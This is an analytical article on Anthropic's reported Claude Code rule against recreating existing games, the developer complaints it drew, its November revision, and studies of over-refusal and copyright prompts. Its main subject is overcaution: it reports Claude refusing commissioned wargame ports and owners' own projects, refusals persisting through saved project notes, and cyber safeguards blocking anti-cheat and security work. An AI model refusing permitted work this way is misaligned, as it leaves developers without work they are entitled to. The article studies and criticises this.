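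The rule also covers more than the stated reason does. Osmani objected to infringement, but an owner's remake or a copy of an openly licensed game doesn't infringe anyone's rights. Osmani didn't explain the broader wording, but Anthropic may have chosen it because a model can recognise a famous game far more easily than it can check a contract.

Osmani wrote that original games, genre games and games made from a user's own material were "meant to keep working", and he asked to hear about mistakes. The request shows that he thought mistakes were possible, but Blake wrongly presents the post as an admission that the rule had already blocked legitimate tasks, including security research.

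Several writers suspected Anthropic was really worried about being sued. Parreno asked on 30 October whether everyone else would follow Anthropic's lead "to avoid lawsuits". Takahashi suggested Anthropic may be trying to reduce the risk of copyright claims, and had asked the company for further comment.

Blake made the most detailed case, linking the rule to a lawsuit over books. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco found that Anthropic's training of its models on copyrighted works was fair use, an exception in American law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But the judge also found that keeping more than seven million pirated books in a central library was infringement. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the library. Blake thinks the company has learned that it can be liable both for the material that goes into Claude, which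 the settlement dealt with, and for what Claude produces, which the game rule covers.

The case doesn't support the second half of the comparison. The judge found infringement in Anthropic's own collection of books, not in what customers made using Claude, so the settlement can't show that the company would be liable for a customer's copy of a game. Blake also cites no statement from Anthropic that connects the two.

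Anthropic may well have become more careful after its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and its lawyers may have asked for the rule. That would be compatible with what Osmani wrote, since a policy against infringement protects Anthropic as well as game studios. But the settlement doesn't explain the timing well. The first rule appeared thirteen months after the settlement and only five weeks after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, the model it applied to.

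## What developers complained about

On 30 October, the day Addy Osmani asked to hear about mistakes, the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC reported one on GitHub. Claude Code had stopped helping the company make personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. Constantin, who read the complaints on Claude Code's public GitHub tracker, gives the fullest account of the case.

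### The Conflict Simulations case

A board wargame usually comes with a map, many cardboard counters that stand for military units, and a long rulebook. A digital version puts the map and counters on a screen and may also enforce the rules, such as how far a unit can move through a forest. The developer has no original program to copy, but the first rule forbade reproducing a specific existing game and didn't say "video game", so it covered these versions too.

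The owner wrote that around 27 October Claude Code began receiving "a server-side instruction" to refuse game work. It now refused to work on the wargames, citing an instruction against reproducing games. In complaint 106167, the owner objected to a blanket rule that "cannot tell the difference between piracy and commissioned professional work".

The word "blanket" is a little unfair, since the first rule permitted original games and genre games, but the rest of the objection is sound. The rule had no exception for commissioned work, and Claude couldn't have checked who had commissioned it.

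Anthropic's support bot told the owner that the policy covers all customers, with no exception. That is true of the usage policy, but the policy forbids infringing someone's rights, and the bot didn't address the owner's argument that this work didn't. Osmani was more helpful, telling customers to send him anything of theirs that Claude had turned down. A customer who contacted support and never saw Osmani's post on X could easily have concluded that there was nobody to ask. Both of the owner's support tickets later reached Anthropic's staff, and the owner filed an appeal.

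The owner asked Anthropic for two changes. One was to aim the rule at real copyright infringement. This would bring the rule closer to the reason Osmani gave for it, but make it harder for Claude to apply. Infringement can depend on who holds the rights, what they have agreed to, and how much of the original artwork and text the digital wargame reproduces, and a project folder rarely contains all of that information.

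Developers also asked for a way to verify professionals. Anthropic already has one for security work, the Cyber Verification Program. Knowing who is asking helps a great deal there, because an honest tester and a criminal may type the same request. It helps less with games, because a professional with a registered company could still accept a commission from someone who has no rights in the game. Anthropic would therefore have to check permission for each title. A studio with three old games could manage that, but a business that adapts a different game for each client would have new paperwork with every job.

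### What it means to own a wargame

"Clients who own the games" could mean publishers who hold the rights or hobbyists who bought a boxed copy. The word "personalised" suggests hobbyists but doesn't rule out publishers.

A commenter on the GitHub thread wanted to know whether the owner's clients were rights holders. Unless the work was for the rights holders, the commenter said, it was no different from any other reverse-engineered port. "Reverse-engineered" is a loose description of a program written from a printed rulebook, but the commenter's main point is hard to answer.

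If a publisher commissioned the work, Claude declined something that Osmani's explanation seemed to allow, and the case is an over-refusal. If the client has only bought a copy of the game, Claude did roughly what Anthropic wanted, and the owner is objecting to the rule itself. The complaint doesn't resolve whether buying a copy gives someone the right to have it adapted, which is a question of copyright law.

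### Refusals that began with a question

The owner later added that Claude had kept building the wargames after the rule reportedly arrived. Claude began refusing only after the owner asked it to check whether the rule affected their projects, and it continued to refuse in new sessions on the same code.

If the rule had been in the system prompt since 27 October, Claude had received it with every request for days and kept working. A plausible explanation is that two sentences on games in a long prompt may have little effect when the owner asks Claude to fix a bug in how artillery fires across a river. But if the owner asks whether the rule covers the project, Claude has to compare the two directly, and under a literal reading, the rule does cover it. That answer then stays in the conversation, where it can influence replies to later requests, including bug fixes.

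This doesn't explain the new sessions, which start without the old conversation. Another suggestion on the thread was that the refusal had been recorded in the project's memory (Claude's saved notes) or its Git history, the log of changes to the code, each with a short message. If Claude had saved a note such as "this project breaks the rule on games", it would have seen that note at the start of the next session. A message in the Git history could have had the same effect if Claude read it while looking through recent changes. The owner said they would try to clear the refusal out.

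The quickest check would be to look through the notes and Git messages for one about the rule. Finding one would show that Claude could have read it in later sessions, but not that it caused the refusals. To test that, the owner could make two copies of the project and remove the notes and Git history from one. They would then run the same request several times in each copy, because the model's replies vary, using the same model on the same day. If Claude refused mainly in the untouched copy, something in the notes or history was responsible, and restoring them one at a time would show which. Clearing everything and trying again a week later would prove much less, because Anthropic could have changed the rule in the meantime, as it did.

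Another possibility is that the rule reached this account later than 27 October. The owner could have taken that date from Chasm's post, and VPNLab.io couldn't find the text in its own installation on 30 October. If the rule did arrive later, Claude did the earlier work because nothing in its prompt forbade it, and the owner happened to ask at about the time the rule arrived, when many developers were talking about it. New sessions would have refused because they had the rule too. If this explanation is right, Claude would refuse in both copies of the project.

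If asking Claude about the rule can trigger refusals, Chasm's post may have caused some of them by prompting other developers to ask about an instruction that had not been affecting their work. The post can't explain all the refusals if Leong's order of events is right, because Leong says some developers met refusals before Chasm found the rule. However, Leong doesn't date those refusals.

A saved note would also outlast the rule that led to it. Anthropic can reword an instruction on its servers in minutes, but the note would stay in the developer's files until somebody deleted it or Claude rewrote it. The developer could keep getting refusals based on the old rule after Anthropic had changed it.

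### Other game projects that Claude turned down

Tom's Hardware reported on 31 October that many game developers were describing refusals on their own projects, and Leong called legitimate developers "furious". No one has published a count of the people affected. By 3 November the GitHub tracker had passed entry 106591, more than 400 entries after the Conflict Simulations complaint, but people use it to report every kind of problem with Claude Code. Anyone making a count would have to read the entries and work out what caused each refusal, and would still miss developers who gave up without filing a report.

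The two most detailed complaints about the game rule both involve published board games, which makes them less clear-cut as examples of over-refusal. The clearest example would be Claude refusing to work on an original game because it mistook the game for a copy.

The second is issue 106591. Didymus-True (2026), in *Anthropic cracks down on AI game cloning*, reports that Claude Code refused to help a user build a private online version of a co-operative board game, which is on sale but which the article doesn't name. Claude seems to have applied the first rule as Anthropic wrote it. The board game is a specific, existing game, and nothing in the report suggests that the user published the original. The user's best argument is that the online version was private, but the first rule had no exception for private use. The user therefore disagrees with the rule itself, and the result would have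 been the same if Claude had read it more carefully.

The disagreement is still reasonable. If four friends already own a game and want to play it while they are apart, an online version that only they use probably costs the publisher nothing. But Claude can't tell whether a private version will stay private. Once the game runs in a browser, making it public may take little more than sharing the address.

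Tabletop publishers know how popular an unofficial version can become. Colonist.io, a free website that closely follows the rules and layout of the board game *Catan* but uses different artwork, reported 60 million games and 3.6 million active players in 2025. Pixelborn, a fan-made simulator of the card game *Disney Lorcana*, had hosted more than 6.5 million games by the time Disney had it shut down in 2024. These figures reflect demand for online play but don't measure how many sales the publishers lost, and some players may have gone on to buy the physical game.

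Both sites started before Claude Code existed, so a successful copy never required AI, but AI reduces the work involved. Didymus-True mentions that the software company Sembit used Claude Code in 2025 to make a browser version of *Catan* in four minutes. That version had serious bugs, and parts of the game didn't work. But Sembit made it well before Opus 5.5, and a group of friends might put up with a few bugs.

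Fans who port old video games also had reason to dislike the rule. *Claude Code ограничил воссоздание существующих игр*, an article on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru, reported in its headline that the decompilation and recompilation community was worried. If "recreation" includes ports, Claude would be following the rule correctly when it refused to help these fans, and they would need Anthropic to change the rule. Not all of them wanted that, because DarioSamo and other port makers had spent much of the autumn objecting to AI-made ports, and a rule that stopped Claude from producing them might have suited them.

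### Blocks by the cyber safeguards

Some of the refused work had nothing to do with copying, including the anti-cheat code and the security review that Constantin said set off Anthropic's cyber safeguards.

Protecting a game can look a lot like attacking it. Anti-cheat code looks for programs that interfere with a game, for example by reading its memory to show a player where opponents are hiding. Someone writing it has to describe those tricks in detail and may need similar techniques to detect them. In a security review, a developer searches a game for weaknesses before an attacker finds them, and much of the work is the same as the attacker's. Anthropic's usage policy uses the term "dual-use" for some of the work that its automated safeguards cover.

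Both these developers and a studio that the game rule had stopped from rebuilding its old game could truthfully say that Claude had refused to work on their own games. A headline about developers locked out of their own projects could describe either case, but changing the two sentences on games would help only the studio.

It is less clear whether the game rule affected reverse engineering. On 31 October, Tom's Hardware reported claims that Claude Code, Opus 5.5 or both were blocking harmless reverse engineering. Some users were working with a popular tool called Reverse Engineer Anything. The site wrote that the problem "may be linked" to the game rule. Two days later, it had direct reports of blocked work and Osmani's statement about the rule, but his statement covered only the two sentences on games. The site still wrote only that Anthropic was "possibly" restricting reverse engineering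 too.

There is some reason to suspect that the two restrictions are linked. The reports came at the same time and concerned the same model, and people often make ports by reverse engineering the original. A model told not to recreate games might become wary of a request to take one apart. But the first rule doesn't mention reverse engineering, and it has no obvious bearing on a request to explain how a printer driver works. The cyber safeguards are a simpler explanation for a case like that, because attackers also take programs apart to look for weaknesses. Constantin notes that Tom's Hardware acknowledged the timing of the two restrictions might be a coincidence.

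A developer may be able to tell from how a refusal looks whether the safeguards or the prompt caused it. In June, Willison quoted an announcement from Anthropic's account for developers about Fable 5, the earlier Claude model. When safeguards flagged a request about developing advanced AI models, Claude would now visibly switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, as it already did for flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology. Users would "see this every time it happens". If the safeguards on Opus 5.5 worked the same way, a visible change of model would suggest that they caused the refusal, while a reply from Opus 5.5 itself declining to recreate a game would suggest that the prompt did.

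The announcement came four months before the game rule and was about a different model, so this is only a guide. A developer could also try the same kind of reverse engineering on a program that isn't a game. If Claude refused that too, the game rule probably wouldn't be the cause, though the refusal might come from the model's training rather than the cyber safeguards.

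## The revision reported on 5 November 2026

The first rule lasted about a week. In a second post on X, Addy Osmani wrote that Claude Code had been pushing back on "game projects it should have just built". Tom's Hardware quoted the post on 5 November and reported that when a user wants a copy of an existing game, Claude Code will now offer to make an original one in the same genre.

*Claude Code 2.1.317放宽游戏开发限制* (2026), published a day earlier by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), gives more detail. It names version 2.1.317 as the Claude Code release that contained the change, and dates Osmani's post to 4 November Beijing time. The article appeared just after 2 p.m. in Beijing, so Osmani must have posted on 3 November California time.

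According to 凤凰网, Osmani admitted that the restriction had been too broad and had stopped projects that Claude should have completed. Users can now name an existing game to explain how they want their own to play, and Claude should build an original game of that kind. If a user explicitly asks for a copy, Claude still declines and suggests a game that would give a similar experience.

The article also reports that developers were angry because Claude Code could turn down a project when the user had only mentioned another game as a reference. The best-documented cases from October, two detailed complaints on GitHub, were instead about reproducing a real board game. Someone who wants a new game and mentions an old one to shorten the description has a much better case. Osmani's admission suggests that Claude Code did refuse such requests, but 凤凰网 doesn't say how many people were affected.

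### The two versions compared

Chasm's screenshot shows the exact text of the first rule. The wording of the revised rule isn't available, so this section relies on Osmani's description of how Claude should behave. The new prompt may well keep some of the old text, so a phrase missing from the right-hand column below has not necessarily been removed.

| | First rule | Revised rule, as reported |
|---|---|---|
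| What is allowed | Original games, genre games, and games from the user's own designs and assets | Original games, including those for which the user names an existing game as a reference |
| What is forbidden | A recreation of a specific existing game, even if the user renames it or calls it original | A copy of an existing game, when the user explicitly asks for one |
| What Claude does with a forbidden request | Not stated | Declines to make the copy and offers an original game in the same genre |
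| How Claude treats doubtful cases | Not stated | Naming a game is no longer a reason to refuse; developers can report other mistakes |

Little is new in the first row, since Claude was already supposed to build "games in a genre" under the rule that Parreno quoted in October. The trouble probably came from the next sentence, which banned recreating "a specific existing game". A famous title in a request gives the model an obvious reason to apply that ban, and the first rule included no instruction that a title alone proves very little. The revision seems to add one, which would take only a few words but could affect many requests.

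The ban may have become narrower. The first rule forbade recreating a game whatever the user called the result, so Claude had to consider what it would be making. The revised rule, as 凤凰网 describes it, depends more on what the user asks for. Claude offers an alternative to someone who types "copy this game", but might build the same game for someone who describes it level by level without using the word "copy". If Anthropic kept the phrase about renamed games, Claude would still have a reason to stop partway through. Otherwise, copying a game this way is easier than before.

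The clearest change is that Claude can now propose an original game, where under the first rule it could simply decline. Users aren't allowed anything new, because they could already have asked for an original game in their next message. But they had never seen the two sentences, so after a bare refusal they had to guess whether Claude objected to one title, to the whole genre or to games in general, and some would have given up.

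An offer also works only if somebody can answer it. A developer at the keyboard can accept, argue or explain in a few seconds, but some teams run Claude Code automatically with nobody watching. For them, an offer ends the job much as a refusal would. Claude might instead go ahead with the substitute, which could be worse because the team would get a game it didn't ask for. The reports don't cover this case.

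The revision only partly resolves doubtful cases. Developers no longer have to avoid naming the games that influenced them, which removes one common source of doubt. Determining who owns the original is still as hard for Claude as it was in October, so Osmani again asked people to tell him when Claude wrongly refused to work on their own games.

### Whether Anthropic loosened the ban

Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that Anthropic "loosens Claude's game cloning ban". Taken literally, this is doubtful, because Claude was supposed to refuse requests for clones in October and still is, though it is now also supposed to offer a suggestion. The revision loosens the treatment of developers who weren't asking for a clone. The earlier rule already allowed their requests, but Claude had been refusing some of them, so the change is real for the developers it turned away.

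The article exaggerates the original restriction, which makes the change look bigger. It says the spread of cloning and reverse engineering forced Anthropic "to completely block its AI tools" from such work. The first rule was two sentences in the prompt of one product, running one model, and it didn't mention reverse engineering. 凤凰网 used two headlines for its story. One said that Anthropic had loosened the restriction, and the other, which is safer, said only that Anthropic had modified it.

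The case for "loosens" is stronger if the new prompt applies only when a user explicitly asks for a copy. It would then let through some disguised copies that the first rule was written to catch. Checking this would require the prompt's wording, or trials of the same requests on both versions.

Osmani also seems to have changed his explanation of the restriction. In October he had pointed to the usage policy. According to 凤凰网, he now said that Anthropic wanted Claude to help developers make original work as far as possible, while protecting the makers of existing games from people who use AI to copy them. This fits the revised rule fairly well, since it describes a balance between two groups of developers, and the first rule had favoured one of them too much.

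### Two illustrations

Both of these examples are invented, and they show how the revised rule should work if Claude follows it as Osmani described.

A user opens an empty folder and types, "Make me a copy of *Terraria*." Claude replies that it won't recreate that game, but could build an original one about digging and crafting. It might suggest a world seen from the side, where the player mines blocks for materials to make tools and meets tougher monsters further down. The creatures, map, items and artwork would all be new. If the user agrees, Claude starts work.

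Many users would be happy with this offer. They typed "Terraria" because it was the quickest way to describe a game about digging holes and building a house, and the offer gives them one. A user who wanted *Terraria* itself, perhaps to play it on a device it doesn't support, gets nothing useful from it.

The user might also accept the offer and then steer the game back toward *Terraria* through a series of small requests. They might ask for a giant eyeball that attacks at night, then a guide who moves into the first house, then the same ores in the same order. The first two could belong to many games, but together the requests lead back to *Terraria*. In that case the offer has only postponed the decision about when a genre game becomes a clone, and Claude may have to make it hours into the work.

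Suppose the user had instead typed, "Make a digging game where mining feels as quick as it does in *Terraria*." Claude should now simply build it. The first rule also allowed this game, but a cautious reading could have led Claude to refuse because the request named *Terraria*. The revision matters more for this request than for any other in this example.

In the other example, a developer has spent a year on a game about a lighthouse keeper. The folder contains the design notes, the drawings and most of the code. The developer types, "Add a storm that gets worse each night." Claude has no reason to refuse or offer anything else, so it should read the existing weather code, write the storm and test it. The same should apply even if the design notes say that the storm was inspired by another studio's game.

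The example gets harder if the lighthouse game has been on sale for three years and its developer wants to rebuild it for phones, because the request is now for a specific existing game. Osmani's posts leave little doubt that Claude should help. But if Claude treats the request as one for a copy, the revised rule leads it to offer an original game in the same genre. That offer works well for people who would accept a substitute, but it is the wrong reply here because a developer who already owns a game almost never wants a different one.

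The studios that had worried about being copied could raise the opposite objection. Claude was always allowed to build a rival that borrows a small team's one clever idea and changes everything else, but under the revised rule it will suggest this, unprompted, to someone who has just said they want to copy the game. This is a drawback of making the refusal more helpful, although someone set on copying a small game would probably have thought of changing the characters anyway.

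### What the revision does for each complaint

The revision is only a partial answer for developers whose own games Claude refused to work on. It addresses cases where Claude mistook a new game for a copy because the developer had named an influence. For developers who wanted to rebuild their own game that was already on sale, the reports describe no exception for owners and no new way to prove ownership. The only remedy is Osmani's invitation to report mistakes, which depends on one employee reading replies while the project waits. Developers who still get refusals can also check the project's saved notes for an old one.

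The revision does less for commissioned work. Constantin reported that developers said Claude Code was blocking such work with no exemption, and the later reports don't mention an exemption. The owner of Conflict Simulations had asked for a rule aimed at actual infringement, and developers had asked for a way to verify professionals. Osmani's reported announcement includes neither. His invitation doesn't quite fit a business that does commissioned work either, since it is for developers whose own games Claude has refused, and a commissioned wargame belongs to the client or the client's publisher.

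The new offer is especially unhelpful here because a client who pays for a digital version of the wargame on their shelf won't accept a different wargame about the same battle. The owner might now get a more polite reply and still lose the job. The revision could help with routine work on a half-finished project, such as fixing how supply lines cross a mountain, which is less likely to trigger a refusal if the revised prompt tests for an explicit request to copy. But the owner's trouble began with a direct question about whether the rule covered the work, and that question would probably get the same answer.

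Neither report suggests that Anthropic changed how Claude handles reverse engineering. Tom's Hardware had put the complaint about reverse engineering in the headline of its 2 November article, which said that Opus 5.5 was "actively blocking" such tasks. The opening sentence of its article on the revision mentions both cloning and reverse engineering, so a hurried reader could think that Anthropic had relaxed its treatment of both. But Osmani's second post was about games that Claude should have built.

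Anthropic was also separately adjusting its safeguards in those weeks. According to the Claude Code changelog entry for 30 October, some configurations would now retry a flagged request on another model instead of refusing it. On 9 November the company reworded the sentence about its Cyber Verification Program that appears when the cyber safeguards block something. Anthropic did not say in either entry that the safeguards would flag less. If a refusal comes with a sentence about that programme, the cyber safeguards caused it, and no change to the game rule will help.

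Anthropic disclosed this revision better than it had in October, but only on X. Osmani announced it himself, with a version number, without waiting for a user to find it. Customers who don't follow him had less information. Anthropic's changelog lists no additions or changes concerning games for any release between 31 October and 10 November, including those on 3 and 4 November, either of which would fit the date of his post. Anthropic could have counted the revision as a bug fix, and an entry there would be easy to miss because the page collapses long lists of bug fixes.

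On 30 October the changelog recorded that Claude's guidance on charts now is to answer requests for pie charts with bars. On 9 November it recorded that Claude should treat Inter and Space Grotesk as good default typefaces. A studio deciding whether to rely on Claude Code for a year of work needs to know about the game rule more than about either of these, so it would be hard to argue that a change to that rule is too minor to list.

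### A new switch, and the version number

Some of the anger about secrecy was about control, because Anthropic could change the instructions from its own servers and developers had no separate way to turn this off. Two days after Osmani's post appeared in Beijing, the company added a setting, CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS. It stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags, which Anthropic had used to deliver the first rule, and makes the program use its built-in value for every flag. Anthropic lists the setting among other technical options and doesn't connect it with games.

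Turning off telemetry, the usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic, also stops the fetching, but the new setting does so while leaving telemetry on. The setting has a drawback in auto mode, where Claude Code normally has risky actions checked without interrupting the user. According to another entry from the same day, when feature flags are off, Claude Code asks about or denies any action that Anthropic's servers can't check, unless the developer changes another setting.

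Whether the switch removes the game rule depends on where Anthropic now keeps the text. The revision came with a version number, which is odd because Anthropic didn't need a new version of Claude Code to add the first rule. Anthropic may have moved the rule into the program itself, and turning off feature flags would then leave it in place. Or the servers may send the new text only to recent enough versions of the program.

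A developer on an older version of Claude Code could still be working under the first rule. Anyone who gets a refusal in November like those in October can run "claude --version" before attributing it to the revised rule, and update if the version is below 2.1.317.

### Reactions

Nearly all the published reactions from developers are to the first rule. Leong's article about their anger came out on 2 November, a day or two before the revision, and there is no comparable account of what happened when the same developers tried again. The lack of later complaints is a little encouraging, since a developer who is still blocked has more reason to post than one whose game now builds. But it is weak evidence, because some of those who complained may have switched to another company's model by then, and the press had already covered the complaints.

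A retry by the Conflict Simulations owner would be more informative than general approval, because that case tests the part of the rule that changed least. The most useful report from a satisfied developer would show that a request naming another game was refused in October and fulfilled in November, on the same model and with the old refusal cleared from the project's notes.

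## Refusing or offering an alternative: what studies have found

Research on refusals suggests that offering a different game, as the revised rule has Claude do, should annoy people less than a plain refusal, but the offer doesn't by itself stop Claude from declining legitimate work. A developer who wants to rebuild their own lighthouse game for phones still wouldn't get help with it, however friendly the reply. Wrongful refusals become rarer only if Claude gets better at deciding which requests to decline. The revision may help with that through its other change, under which naming an existing game is no longer a reason to refuse.

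*ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method for adding explanations and constructive alternatives to a model's refusals while preserving the "refusal boundary". If it works as intended, the model declines the same requests as before, but its refusals are more helpful.

### Safe-completions

OpenAI has trained models to do something similar to what the revised rule asks of Claude. Its older method taught models to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how much the result could depend on wording. They asked o3, which was trained with the older method, how to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered in full when they phrased this as a dry engineering question, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly.

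Safe-completion training scores the reply instead of sorting the request. One score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the reply keeps to OpenAI's safety policy, and another measures how helpful it is. The training multiplies them. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, however useful it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, and so earn 0.1. If the model also suggests something useful that the policy allows, its helpfulness might rise to 0.6, and the reward rises with it. (The scores in this example are invented.)

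To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model, meant to differ only in safety training. It ran both on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects, and another model graded the replies. The safe-completion version was slightly more helpful on harmless and ambiguous prompts. On malicious prompts, it scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, because a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with concrete alternatives can score 3, so a model that learns to offer alternatives will score higher almost by definition.

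The human evaluation is more convincing. Reviewers compared the two versions' replies to 2,000 prompts without knowing which was which. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the other reply 30 per cent, with the rest tied. They also rated the two versions about equally safe. But the reviewers judged replies to other people's requests, and someone whose own project has stopped may care less about a well-written alternative.

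OpenAI changed the model through training, whereas Anthropic changed a few sentences in a prompt, so the size of these gains is weak evidence about Claude Code. OpenAI's prompts also covered subjects such as crime, hate speech and private data, not copyright. A partial answer is often the most anyone should get on a dangerous subject, but the owner of the lighthouse game is entitled to a full one.

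The revised rule, as reported, also has the weakness OpenAI was trying to remove, because it depends on whether the user explicitly asks for a copy. The first rule, about the finished game, was closer to OpenAI's approach.

### How people react to different refusals

The best evidence on annoyance comes from *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot exchanges each. Each exchange came with a harmless or malicious motive for the participant to imagine having. The researchers prepared five kinds of reply to each question. In one, called redirection, the chatbot declines and offers something related, which is roughly what Claude is supposed to do under the revised rule.

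The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Reply | Frustration | Helpfulness | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Partial answer | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Redirection | 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Refusal with a reason | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Bare refusal | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Offering an alternative removed only about a fifth of the extra frustration that a bare refusal caused. Giving a reason worked about as well, and people found it more transparent. So Claude would probably do best to explain why it won't copy the game and suggest what it could build instead. The published accounts of the revised rule don't mention giving a reason.

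Partial answers did much better, but the ones in the study were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything had been left out. Although an original game in the requested genre may resemble a partial answer, hiding the substitution would be a bad way to write software, because a developer needs to know whether Claude is building the game they requested.

Whether Claude has built anything yet also matters. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the parts of a refusal, distinguishes between offering an alternative and carrying it out. Under the revised rule, Claude offers an alternative without building it, so a user who wants it only has to send one more message.

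Zheng and colleagues left out copyright requests because they considered them "typically unambiguously harmful". The complaints about Claude Code suggest otherwise, at least for games. The study's participants were also playing a role in a short exchange, with no deadline or client, and couldn't reply to the chatbot. A developer can reply to Claude's offer, which may make the offer more useful than the study suggests. But a developer who has lost an afternoon's work may also be far angrier than a study participant.

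*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) concludes that the benefits of explaining a refusal "may depend on how frequently refusals occur". That study was about chatbots that decline because they don't know the answer, so it is only weak evidence that a good explanation from Claude might help less when repeated.

None of this shows whether offering an alternative leads to fewer wrongful refusals. Zheng and colleagues decided in advance which requests the chatbot would refuse, so the number of refusals couldn't change.

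### Counting wrongful refusals

Researchers measure over-refusal by sending a model requests it should accept and counting how many it declines. They also need a set of requests it should decline, because a model that agrees to everything would get a perfect score on the first set.

The acceptable requests have to be hard enough that the model might get them wrong. *PurpCode* (2025), a project on safer code generation, used 750 harmless requests that resemble cyber-attacks and 589 short coding requests that its researchers picked by hand from more than 3,000. It used a language model to identify refusals because matching set phrases was less accurate.

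In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 game requests are for copies the rule is meant to stop, and the other 900 are legitimate. A narrow rule catches only the obvious copies. Broadening it catches most of the disguised ones too, but also more projects that merely look like copies.

| | Copies stopped, of 100 | Legitimate projects stopped, of 900 | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
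| Narrow rule | 60 | 9 | 13% |
| Broad rule | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The broad rule stops 30 more copies and 81 more legitimate projects. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a copy does, how much a blocked developer loses, and how common copying is. If 20 of the 1,000 requests were for copies, the broad rule would stop 18 of them along with 98 legitimate projects, and about 84 per cent of its refusals would be wrong.

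Adding an offer to the broad rule changes none of these figures. The 90 developers with legitimate projects still don't get the work they asked for, though some may accept a substitute. An offer can also hide the problem from a tester who only counts refusal phrases, for example if Claude proposes a different game to the owner of the lighthouse game without writing "I can't".

### Over-refusal in coding agents

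Current models rarely refuse ordinary requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models declined 3 to 10 per cent of a standard set of 100 harmless requests, and Claude Opus 5 declined 4 per cent. The rate can be lower in programming. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of 17 models, found one wrongful refusal among 1,547 replies to solvable coding tasks.

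These averages can hide severe problems in particular fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three leading models refused more than half of the biology prompts written as legitimate research requests. A model could therefore do well on general coding tests and still turn away many people who want to rebuild an old game.

*SkillShield* (2026) provides the closest evidence on how a rule's wording affects a coding agent. The researchers added security rules to the system prompts of six models and gave them 731 ordinary programming tasks. In 32 of the 36 combinations of rules and model, the model refused at most 0.68 per cent of the tasks, or about five.

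Refusals were much more common with one combination, in which a set of rules based on broad principles made a model called Qwen3 refuse 16.3 per cent of the tasks, or about 119. Under more specific rules, the same model refused 0.27 per cent, or about two. According to *SkillShield*, this is because the specific rules usually named command patterns that don't occur in ordinary work, whereas the broad ones relied on signals that harmless tasks can share.

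The first rule on games had a similar weakness, because Claude could treat a famous title as a sign of copying. Telling it not to should reduce wrongful refusals, and this is the best reason to expect the revision to work. The size of the effect is hard to predict, since broad principles caused that much trouble in only one combination. *SkillShield* also used tasks unrelated to copying and examined a single reply to each, whereas Claude Code can refuse hours into a job.

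A test also has to identify what caused each refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* explains that a refusal can come from a check on the request by the company running the model, the model's own reply, or a filter on the finished output. The game rule works through the model's own reply. Anthropic's cyber safeguards are separate and can be erratic, and rewording the game rule would not fix that. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that requests to Claude Fable 5.1 containing forty harmless digits were never refused when the digits ran together, but 44 per cent were refused with the label "cyber" when the digits were separated by spaces.

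A refusal cannot be judged by the model's stated reason alone. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT models sometimes declined to repeat Wikipedia passages, citing their length and "copyright policies". Wikipedia lets people reuse its text, so these refusals were overcautious. The researchers also doubted the explanation about length, because the same models had agreed to repeat longer passages.

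### System prompts as copyright protection

A system prompt can reduce copying but doesn't reliably stop it. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, compared several ways of preventing a model from reproducing protected text. In one experiment, they gave two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model a news article or book passage as background, then asked each to continue the text from its opening words. They tried six system prompts and reported results for the best one.

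Each method's score is how often its output was less similar to the original than the output of another method picked at random. On news articles, the system prompt raised the smaller model's score from 25.4 to 59.1 per cent, but the larger model's only from 15.9 to 28.4. These scores compare methods, so they don't mean that the prompt prevented 59 per cent of copying. The prompt barely affected the models' general abilities, but some replies still reproduced long stretches of the original.

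One alternative was a filter that blocked exact matches with protected text, but the model's output often got past it because of a small misspelling or an extra space. Another approach, further training to remove the protected text from the model, also removed facts that anyone may repeat. A system prompt is easy to add and does little damage by comparison, which helps explain why companies use it despite its gaps.

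Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models follow instructions much better, but the basic limitation remains. *SCOPE* (2025), a later study of copied text, used a system prompt as one of its points of comparison and noted that this method depends on the model's "internal compliance with the instruction". The prompt for GPT4DFCI, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's assistant, has included the instruction "Avoid copyright infringement" since January 2025, which *Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2025) calls a "pragmatic first step".

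Pictures of famous characters are a little closer to games. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) found that instructions could steer image models away from copying characters. The instructions seemed less reliable with larger models when the request named the character, perhaps because those models had memorised more. The researchers judged that a simple change to Mickey Mouse's face and clothes avoided infringement, but that Pikachu in different clothes and some different colours was still too close to the original.

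The newest relevant study, *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), tested AI agents by having them choose a picture for a website, a product or a slide presentation. Half of the 200 pictures were in the public domain and half were protected stock photographs. The two kinds looked equally good, and an agent could tell them apart by opening a file's copyright notice. On the website task, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus chose a protected picture 38.3 per cent of the time. When the request included a reminder about copyright law, that fell to 10.8 per cent. For people doing the same task, the rate fell from 35.7 per cent to zero.

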